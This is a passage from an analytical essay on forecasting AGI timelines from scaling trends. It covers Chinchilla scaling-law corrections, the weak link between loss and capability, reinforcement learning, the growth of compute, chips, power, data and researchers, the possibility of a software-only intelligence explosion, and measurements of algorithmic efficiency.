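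Hoffmann and colleagues' published fit contained mistakes. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from the colours in one of the original charts. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the exponents had made the match worse. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required about 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

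With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 34%. But the corrected value of E is 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, which leaves a reducible error of about 0.16 at Chinchilla's scale instead of 0.25. The predicted losses in the bottom two rows of the table are below 1.82, so if the corrected fit is right, no amount of scaling with the same kind of model and data would reach them.

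The correction did not change the advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20, and the corrected formula gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow because the formula's exponents for parameters and tokens are nearly equal.

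### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

A grind argument depends on the scaling law holding for models not yet trained. Chinchilla was an encouraging test of this. Hoffmann and colleagues used three sets of experiments to predict that Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, would have performed better with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. In one set, the largest run used 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's compute. Chinchilla had roughly the predicted number of parameters and amount of data, and it clearly outperformed Gopher with the same compute.

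Forecasting the loss itself is harder than forecasting how best to allocate a compute budget. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested whether the Chinchilla formula could predict high-compute runs from low-compute ones and found that it predicted them poorly, with errors that grew as the gap in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one collection of runs, where the formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. When only a restricted subset of those runs was available for fitting, a modified formula had less than a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the fitted range. The Chinchilla formula itself may therefore be partly at fault, and developers may still find a better one.

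Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that an error in the exponent matters more the further a forecaster extrapolates. If the exponent is wrong by 0.02, the predicted reducible error is off by about 5% after a tenfold increase in compute and about 20% after a 10,000-fold increase. The curve can also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their results, so projections from their smallest models differed from those from their largest.

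Scaling-law estimates have also been hard to reproduce, particularly those based on small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, finds that with rigorous tuning the laws appear even in models with a few million parameters, though it urges care in extrapolating them. There is strong evidence that loss keeps falling as developers scale up, but much weaker evidence for any particular loss value extrapolated across several orders of magnitude.

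### From lower error to greater ability

The scaling law predicts a model's error on text, or loss, not whether the model can write a proof or run a company. To forecast AGI from loss, a forecaster also needs to know how loss relates to ability, and that relation is much looser.

An early sceptical post, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, disputed the enthusiasts' argument. It accepted that more compute and data would keep reducing the loss, but predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that they would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities. The second prediction now looks wrong. In 2025 Patel pointed out to Sutton that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the post had identified a real gap in the argument, because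 a forecaster could not have predicted the date of that result from the loss curve.

One reason is that many tasks have a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that loss can fall smoothly while a score with a pass mark changes abruptly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. At 90% reliability per step, it completes the task 12% of the time. This rises to 36% at 95% reliability and 82% at 99%. A forecaster who saw only the final scores would think the model had suddenly acquired the skill.

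Scores can also stop rising while an AI system is still improving. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses a standard model of test results, which assumes that the chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the system's ability and the question's difficulty. With typical settings, a two-unit gain in ability raises the chance from 2% to 12% on a very hard question, from 27% to 73% on a moderate one, and from 88% to 98% on an easy one. A benchmark made up mostly of easy or very hard questions will therefore hide much of the progress.

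The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a low loss may hide weakness in the skill that matters. Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was trained with about half of Chinchilla's compute. Chinchilla predicted most of the 19 kinds of text in a standard collection better than Jurassic-1 did, but Jurassic-1 was better on two, including mathematics problems.

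Compute alone is a rough guide to benchmark scores. Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, which was more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests, which reduces some of the noise. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on it and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 50% more ability than a score of 100. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167, a gain of 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5. The rise is fast, but the index cannot show how much of it came from compute, because developers changed their methods and data during those months as well as their budgets.

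### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Predicting text is now only the first stage of training, called pretraining. In the second stage, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers also let some models, known as reasoning models, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which uses more compute on each question. The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining, so it does not predict the gains from reinforcement learning or from longer reasoning.

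Epoch AI looked for those gains in four measures of capability. Three of them were the ECI, an index built from mathematics tests, and the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes half the time. On all three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain.

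This is good evidence that something in the new approach worked, but it doesn't show how much capability each FLOP added. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and higher spending on both arrived within a few months, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects. Its curves also plot capability against time, so they would look the same whether each unit of compute had become more productive or developers had bought more compute.

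The returns from reinforcement learning might be poor. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero had to be trained separately for each game. Patel reported in the interview with Sutton that Ord wondered whether reinforcement learning in general supplies so little information that a system can learn only one thing at a time.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens while attempting a problem, and a checker then marks the answer right or wrong. That verdict carries one bit of information if success and failure were equally likely, and less otherwise. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 0.01 bits. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens of text would have given the model 10,000 predictions to correct.

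Sutton replied that the designers of MuZero had never set out to build one agent for every game. He also argued that an agent learns from everything it senses, of which the reward is a small part. Patel offered a different defence, suggesting that pretraining gives a model a good enough start to get some answers right, so that it can then learn from experience. Sutton rejected this, but the arithmetic supports Patel's view. When the success rate rises from one in a thousand to one in two, each verdict carries nearly 90 times as much information. If the aim is to prove theorems, one bit about whether a proof works may also be more useful than many bits about which word comes next.

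Even if scaling up reinforcement learning gives good returns now, further gains will become more expensive. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, multiplying it by ten increases the total by only 9%. When it takes up half the budget, the same multiplication makes the total 5.5 times as large. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore have come from cheap early increases that developers cannot repeat.

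Developers pay for training once, but they pay for longer reasoning with every answer. A model the size of Chinchilla needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token. At 500 tokens each, a billion answers would take about an eighth of the compute used to train it. At 50,000 tokens each, they would take about twelve times the training compute. This recurring cost is one reason developers often train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model with extra training is cheaper to run. The recurring cost also means that a forecast based only on training compute could give the right date for the first system able to do a job, yet be years too early for one that does it at a reasonable price.

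Extra attempts help most when there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and 300 give 95%. Without a reliable checker, the user can't tell which of the 300 answers to use. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton argues that discovery requires generating variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work, and that ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation step. He credits systems that have it, such as AlphaProof in mathematics and Claude Code in programming, with true discovery.

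The measured gains follow this pattern. Progress sped up on three of the four measures, which are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change, but it warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

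## How fast money, chips, data and research labour have grown

A grind argument can predict a date only if its inputs keep growing at a known rate. The best records are for training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6.

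Developers achieved most of this by spending more. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Some of the extra money pays for longer runs. Epoch AI found that training time grows about 1.4-fold a year, so spending per month of training has grown about 2.5-fold a year (3.5 divided by 1.4).

| Component | Yearly factor |
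|---|---|
| Spending per month of training | 2.5 |
| Length of the training run | 1.4 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49 |
| Product | 5.2 |

The product is close to the measured total, although the figure for computation per dollar starts in 2023 and those for run length and total compute start in 2020. An earlier breakdown by Epoch AI used physical quantities and went back to 2018. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, and developers used 1.69 times as many of them for 1.53 times as long. Those factors multiply to 3.65, below the measured 4.17, because many models lack one or more of the figures. For models with all three, the product grew 4.27 times a year.

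Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Suppose chips and methods improve at a combined continuous rate of g per year. A run of L years that must end on a fixed date then delivers effective compute in proportion to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5.2-fold to 3.7-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

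The steady growth in training compute has already ended for the best models, as opposed to the largest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier whole-numbered generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. New reinforcement-learning methods had made the later stages of training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining could use these methods to match a model with $200 million of pretraining that didn't use them. Each model would get $2 million of later training. Applying the methods to a bigger model would have taken more time, experiments and data than OpenAI had.

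In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied it by 56. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster would therefore have seen a fall when plotting final training runs but rapid growth when plotting total research compute. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the trend, but outsiders will struggle to check this because data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

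### Chips, power and money to 2030

The supply of chips grows more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, though it is not statistically significant.

Frontier developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fivefold each year while supply grew 2.5-fold, their share would double annually, and they would go from using a quarter of the supply to using all of it in two years. Epoch AI expects the leading companies' growth to depend more directly on total chip production as their share rises. AI capital spending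 is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so producing chips much faster would require dramatic economic changes, according to Epoch AI.

Spending has not slowed yet. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending roughly quadruples each year, and OpenAI's roughly triples. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they must borrow, raise money or run down reserves, and spending growth depends more on investors' expectations.

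The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. In September 2024 the record was 100,000, and Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every seven months. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site passes Colossus 2 before Hyperion does, the doubling time will lengthen to at least about 11 months.

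The biggest data centres now approach a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. AI as a whole draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by The Economist of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

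In a 2024 report on whether scaling could continue through 2030, Epoch AI estimated that chip production would allow a training run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Five more years of fivefold annual growth would bring the largest run to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, which is above the central estimate but within the range. The money looks harder to find than the chips, because Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, and five years of growth at 3.5 times a year would raise the cost of a single run to about $260 billion.

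Epoch AI's publications differ on how long this growth will last. *Trends in AI* says the trends appear set to continue through 2030. An Epoch AI newsletter predicts that compute growth will slow soon, because investors will want to see returns at one scale before they pay for the next, and because larger projects take longer to get from approval to a working product. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts the slowdown at the end of the decade. It calculates that the raw speed of frontier training systems rose about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

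### Data as something people have to make

Developers got most of their early training text cheaply because people had already written it for other reasons. In a 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and expected it to grow by half by 2030, to about 750 trillion. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the data requirement grows with the square root of compute. A run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 1.7 × 10^15 tokens, or 1,300 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. That is more than the indexed web would hold in 2030, and a lot of that text would be low quality. Epoch AI thought that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the available data, so a shortage by 2030 is possible but far from certain.

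Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data. Developers pay experts to write and grade answers. They also commission training environments, each with a task, the software in which a model attempts it, and a way to score the result. This is grind in the ordinary sense, since a company can get more tasks by hiring more people to write them. But forecasters have almost nothing to extrapolate. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and suggested piecing some together from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

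The indirect evidence suggests that purpose-built tasks were scarce in 2025. Epoch AI gave a lack of suitable data as one reason OpenAI did not scale up GPT-5's later training further. It also cited an estimate that developers could increase such training tenfold every four months, and thought they could not go faster partly because environments take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of web text to be a one-time gain. They think companies may be able to expand the supply of data for later training more easily, partly because AI systems could help design the environments.

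### Ever more researchers

The record of research labour is less encouraging for extrapolation. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, compared the pace of progress in several industries with the number of people working on it. It found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that steady progress generally needs ever more research effort, from agriculture to semiconductors. Moore's law was Armstrong and Sotala's best example of predictable grind, and it stayed predictable because the industry kept adding researchers.

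Economists often describe the pattern with an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of growth:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. When growth is steady, the growth rate of A is λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of R. If λ = 1 and φ = 0, efficiency triples every year if effort does, but with constant effort it improves by the same absolute amount each year. In that case, if the first doubling takes one year, the next takes two and the one after that four.

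Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025. That growth cannot last, because a company with 3,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would need 177 million after ten years. Unless progress can continue with a smaller increase in effort, AI systems will have to do much of the extra research.

### Whether AI can replace researchers when experiments need chips

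AI research takes both thought and experiments, and experiments need chips however clever the researcher is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments and other training runs used the rest. A company that added a million artificial researchers but no chips might therefore make little extra progress.

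The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computation, and companies respond by using 20% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 2. Inputs are substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Taxis and drivers are complements because a firm with ten cars gains very little from a hundredth driver.

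The table illustrates what this means for research. It starts with labour and compute equally important, holds compute fixed, and multiplies labour.

| Increase in labour | Research effort, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

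Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the real elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The title refers to a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without extra hardware. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

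They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies did not shift their spending towards labour. Under this assumption, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

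Whether an explosion is plausible depends on which of the two versions is used. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires φ to exceed 1, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have produced one unaided. Whitfill and Wu found this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which earlier work suggests is possible.

Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle the question. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and guessed some of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. When they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate for the first version fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. A wrong but constant ratio would not bias the estimates, but they warned that a changing one could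 make the estimate based on large experiments badly wrong.

Tom Davidson is more optimistic about progress on fixed hardware. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he concludes there is a good chance compute would not be the obstacle. One argument for this view is that better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

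Some direct evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. METR had AI agents try to speed up a record-setting program from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found genuine speedups. METR estimated that the agents were better value than human experts only up to a budget of somewhere between $0 and $3,000. An expert needs about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, so the savings were small. Experiments accounted for around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thought its set-up wasted some of that money.

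Even with enough chips, a million researchers may hinder one another. Phil Trammell argues in a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* that difficulty dividing up research and recombining the results may limit its pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do, but assumes no shortage of compute.

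### What the laboratories report about their own automation

The most dramatic figures come from the AI companies. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff estimated that Claude made them roughly four times as productive. But only 4 of 18 surveyed thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of work on the surrounding software. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

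All of these are self-reported, and none of them measures research progress. Code is easier to count than discoveries, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. METR's survey of technical workers, also self-reported, produced lower estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, has been doubling roughly every month. This shows heavy use but doesn't measure what the agents achieve.

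Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to test whether AI progress already sustains itself, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that a 15% increase in research effort makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which raises the index by one point. Progress would therefore sustain itself if each one-point gain raised research effort by 15%. If each gain raised effort by more than that, progress would accelerate even with human labour and training compute fixed.

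Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. A fourfold improvement in productivity over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a ninefold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues considered even the fourfold figure very likely too high. Productivity at human tasks also overstates the gain in total research effort, since labour is only one input.

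The threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly gain. With that estimate, and research effort still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7% and the self-reported gain exceeds it. Faster recent growth in research effort would push the threshold back up. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current value.

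### What happens if the inputs slow down

If accumulated resources cause AI progress, progress should slow when resources grow more slowly. Forecasters who cite compute growth as evidence for an early date have to accept this too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how large the effect could be for METR's time horizon, which had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

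In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves according to Jones's equation, but with experimental compute as the only research input. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. Halving compute's exponential growth rate, for example from 5 times a year to 2.2 times, would stretch a seven-month doubling time to fourteen months. If the model also included human researchers, and their numbers kept growing at the old rate, the horizon's growth rate would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

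As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Developers had used nearly the same methods for all the models in each family. Models with ten times the training compute had roughly 2.8 times the horizon. On logarithmic axes, the relation between compute and horizon was close to a straight line, with some flattening at the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The table shows how much later each milestone arrives than it would if compute kept growing at its old rate.

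| Length of task | Reliability | Returns to compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | Constant | 2 years |
| One week | 50% | Diminishing | 7 years |
| One month | 50% | Constant | 4 years (2033, not 2029) |
| One month | 80% | Constant | 7 years |

More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown. The predicted dates may be too late, since reasoning models have improved faster on this measure than the long-run trend. The model also excludes a software-only explosion by assumption, so its results are not evidence against one. If AI systems can replace researchers without needing many more chips, the delays could be much shorter. One contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter doubts that they can, because experimental compute and real-world data are in short supply. He expects current trends, which point to the full automation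 of remote work in around a decade, to slow by default.

Recent history is rough evidence against a simple link between compute and progress. Growth in the supply of new AI chips fell sharply after 2023, while capabilities sped up over roughly the same period. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the new reasoning methods. The leading companies were taking a larger share of the world's chips, so growth in their own compute did not slow as much as growth in supply. But the speed-up coincided more closely with the arrival of a new training method than with any jump in chip supply.

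## Whether better algorithms are a separate source of progress

Grind arguments that use effective compute treat training compute and algorithmic efficiency as separate sources of growth. But some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the measured growth in efficiency may come from the increase in training compute. A forecaster who treats the two as independent would expect efficiency to keep rising after training compute stops growing.

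### How fast efficiency has grown

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the best-known measurements of algorithmic progress. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency had risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year.

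Ho and colleagues inferred the 22,000-fold figure from the size, training data and performance of published models. Nobody trained a 2012 design on a 2023 budget to check it. They fitted a scaling law in which efficiency grows exponentially with publication date, at one rate for the whole field. Two models from the same month therefore count as equally well designed, whoever built them. Ho called that assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026.

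The economist Parker Whitfill argued that a link between companies' spending and the quality of their methods could bias Ho's estimate in either direction. If the companies with the biggest budgets also have the best methods, for example, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. If companies with poor methods spend more to make up for them, compute looks less useful than it is. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his estimate.

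Estimates based on newer models and benchmark scores are mostly higher. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published a main estimate of 6-fold a year. An alternative regression gave 20-fold, and direct comparisons between models gave a central value of 10-fold, with individual results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, produced the highest figures. For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that score, and fits a line to estimate how quickly this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline across scores is 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, performed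 better than the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, while using roughly a tenth of the training compute.

One objection is that this method is unstable, giving yearly gains from 2-fold to 30,000-fold depending on the score chosen. Ho gives the extreme case of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that difference implies a 244-million-fold gain (5^12). A critic also suspected that the result was largely due to two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. But excluding them lowered the weighted average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

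A more serious problem for AGI forecasts is that catching up is easier than being first. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance and took about 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original model, which distillation needs. Part of newer models' scores may also come from training aimed at the benchmarks, or from longer reasoning, which uses compute that these estimates do not count.

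| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, overall judgement, 2025 | Catch-up, including later training | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, overall guess, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

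The two overall judgements have 80% ranges and the others have 95% ranges. Every range includes yearly gains of 3-fold and 20-fold. Over five years, these compound to 243-fold and 3.2 million-fold, so a forecaster can learn little more from these measurements than that efficiency has been improving quickly.

### Testing the methods one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt the older methods, trained models with them, and expressed the results as compute-equivalent gains. If an old method takes 10^17 FLOP to reach some level of error and a new one takes 10^16, the gain is 10.

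The comparison runs from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to the Transformer. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and passes a summary of the earlier text to the next step. Language models mostly used this design until Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017. A Transformer computes how each token relates to the others and can process a whole passage in parallel during training. Developers have since replaced many of the Transformer's parts.

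In their ablation experiments, Gundlach and colleagues changed one part of a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters) and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
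| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a non-linear function inside the network | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains measured for individual changes overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to make a "retro" Transformer, the individual results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. They compare reverting one component at a time to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run far worse than a real Model T because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

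The gain over the whole transition was also smaller than the separate gains implied. At this small scale, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, rather than 21.7 times. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates for changes they had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only part of the network, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The result is about 76, which is smaller than Ho's 22,000 by a factor of 290.

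### How a gain can grow without new ideas

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor by training each design at a dozen or more sizes. Reducible error fell with compute C roughly as C^−0.067 for the LSTM, C^−0.089 for the retro Transformer and C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer. The two Transformers' exponents are close, so the changes since 2017 hardly affected how well Transformers scale. Switching from AdamW to the older SGD also made little difference to the exponent.

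A difference in exponents makes the compute-equivalent gain depend on scale. Suppose the old method's reducible error is A × C^−a and the new method's is B × C^−b, with b larger than a. Let f be the gain, so that the new method matches the old one with C/f of compute:

B × (C/f)^−b = A × C^−a

Solving for f gives

f = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If a/b is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, so ten thousand times more compute multiplies it by 10^0.8, or about 6.3. The right-hand column of the table uses the measured exponents, for which a/b is about 0.72.

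| Increase in compute | Growth in gain, a/b = 0.8 | Growth in gain, a/b = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 10,000 times | 6.3 times | 13 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 16 times | 48 times |

Here C is the compute that the old method uses. If C is instead the new model's compute, and the gain is how many times more the old method would have needed to match it, the exponent is b/a − 1. The same ten-thousandfold increase in compute then raises the gain tenfold when a/b is 0.8. Either way, the gain grows even if nobody invents anything in the meantime, and an observer who compares each year's models with a 2012 baseline will still record steady algorithmic progress.

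Changing how developers divide their compute can have a similar effect. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured putting most extra compute into more parameters, so that with compute C, parameters grow as C^0.73 and training tokens as only C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 correction, to increase both in equal proportion, makes little difference near 10^20 FLOP, where the two rules choose similar models. Above that, models built to the 2020 rule fall increasingly short of data. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from the correction is 3.7-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 46-fold for one of 10^25.

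### Two changes and a long extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

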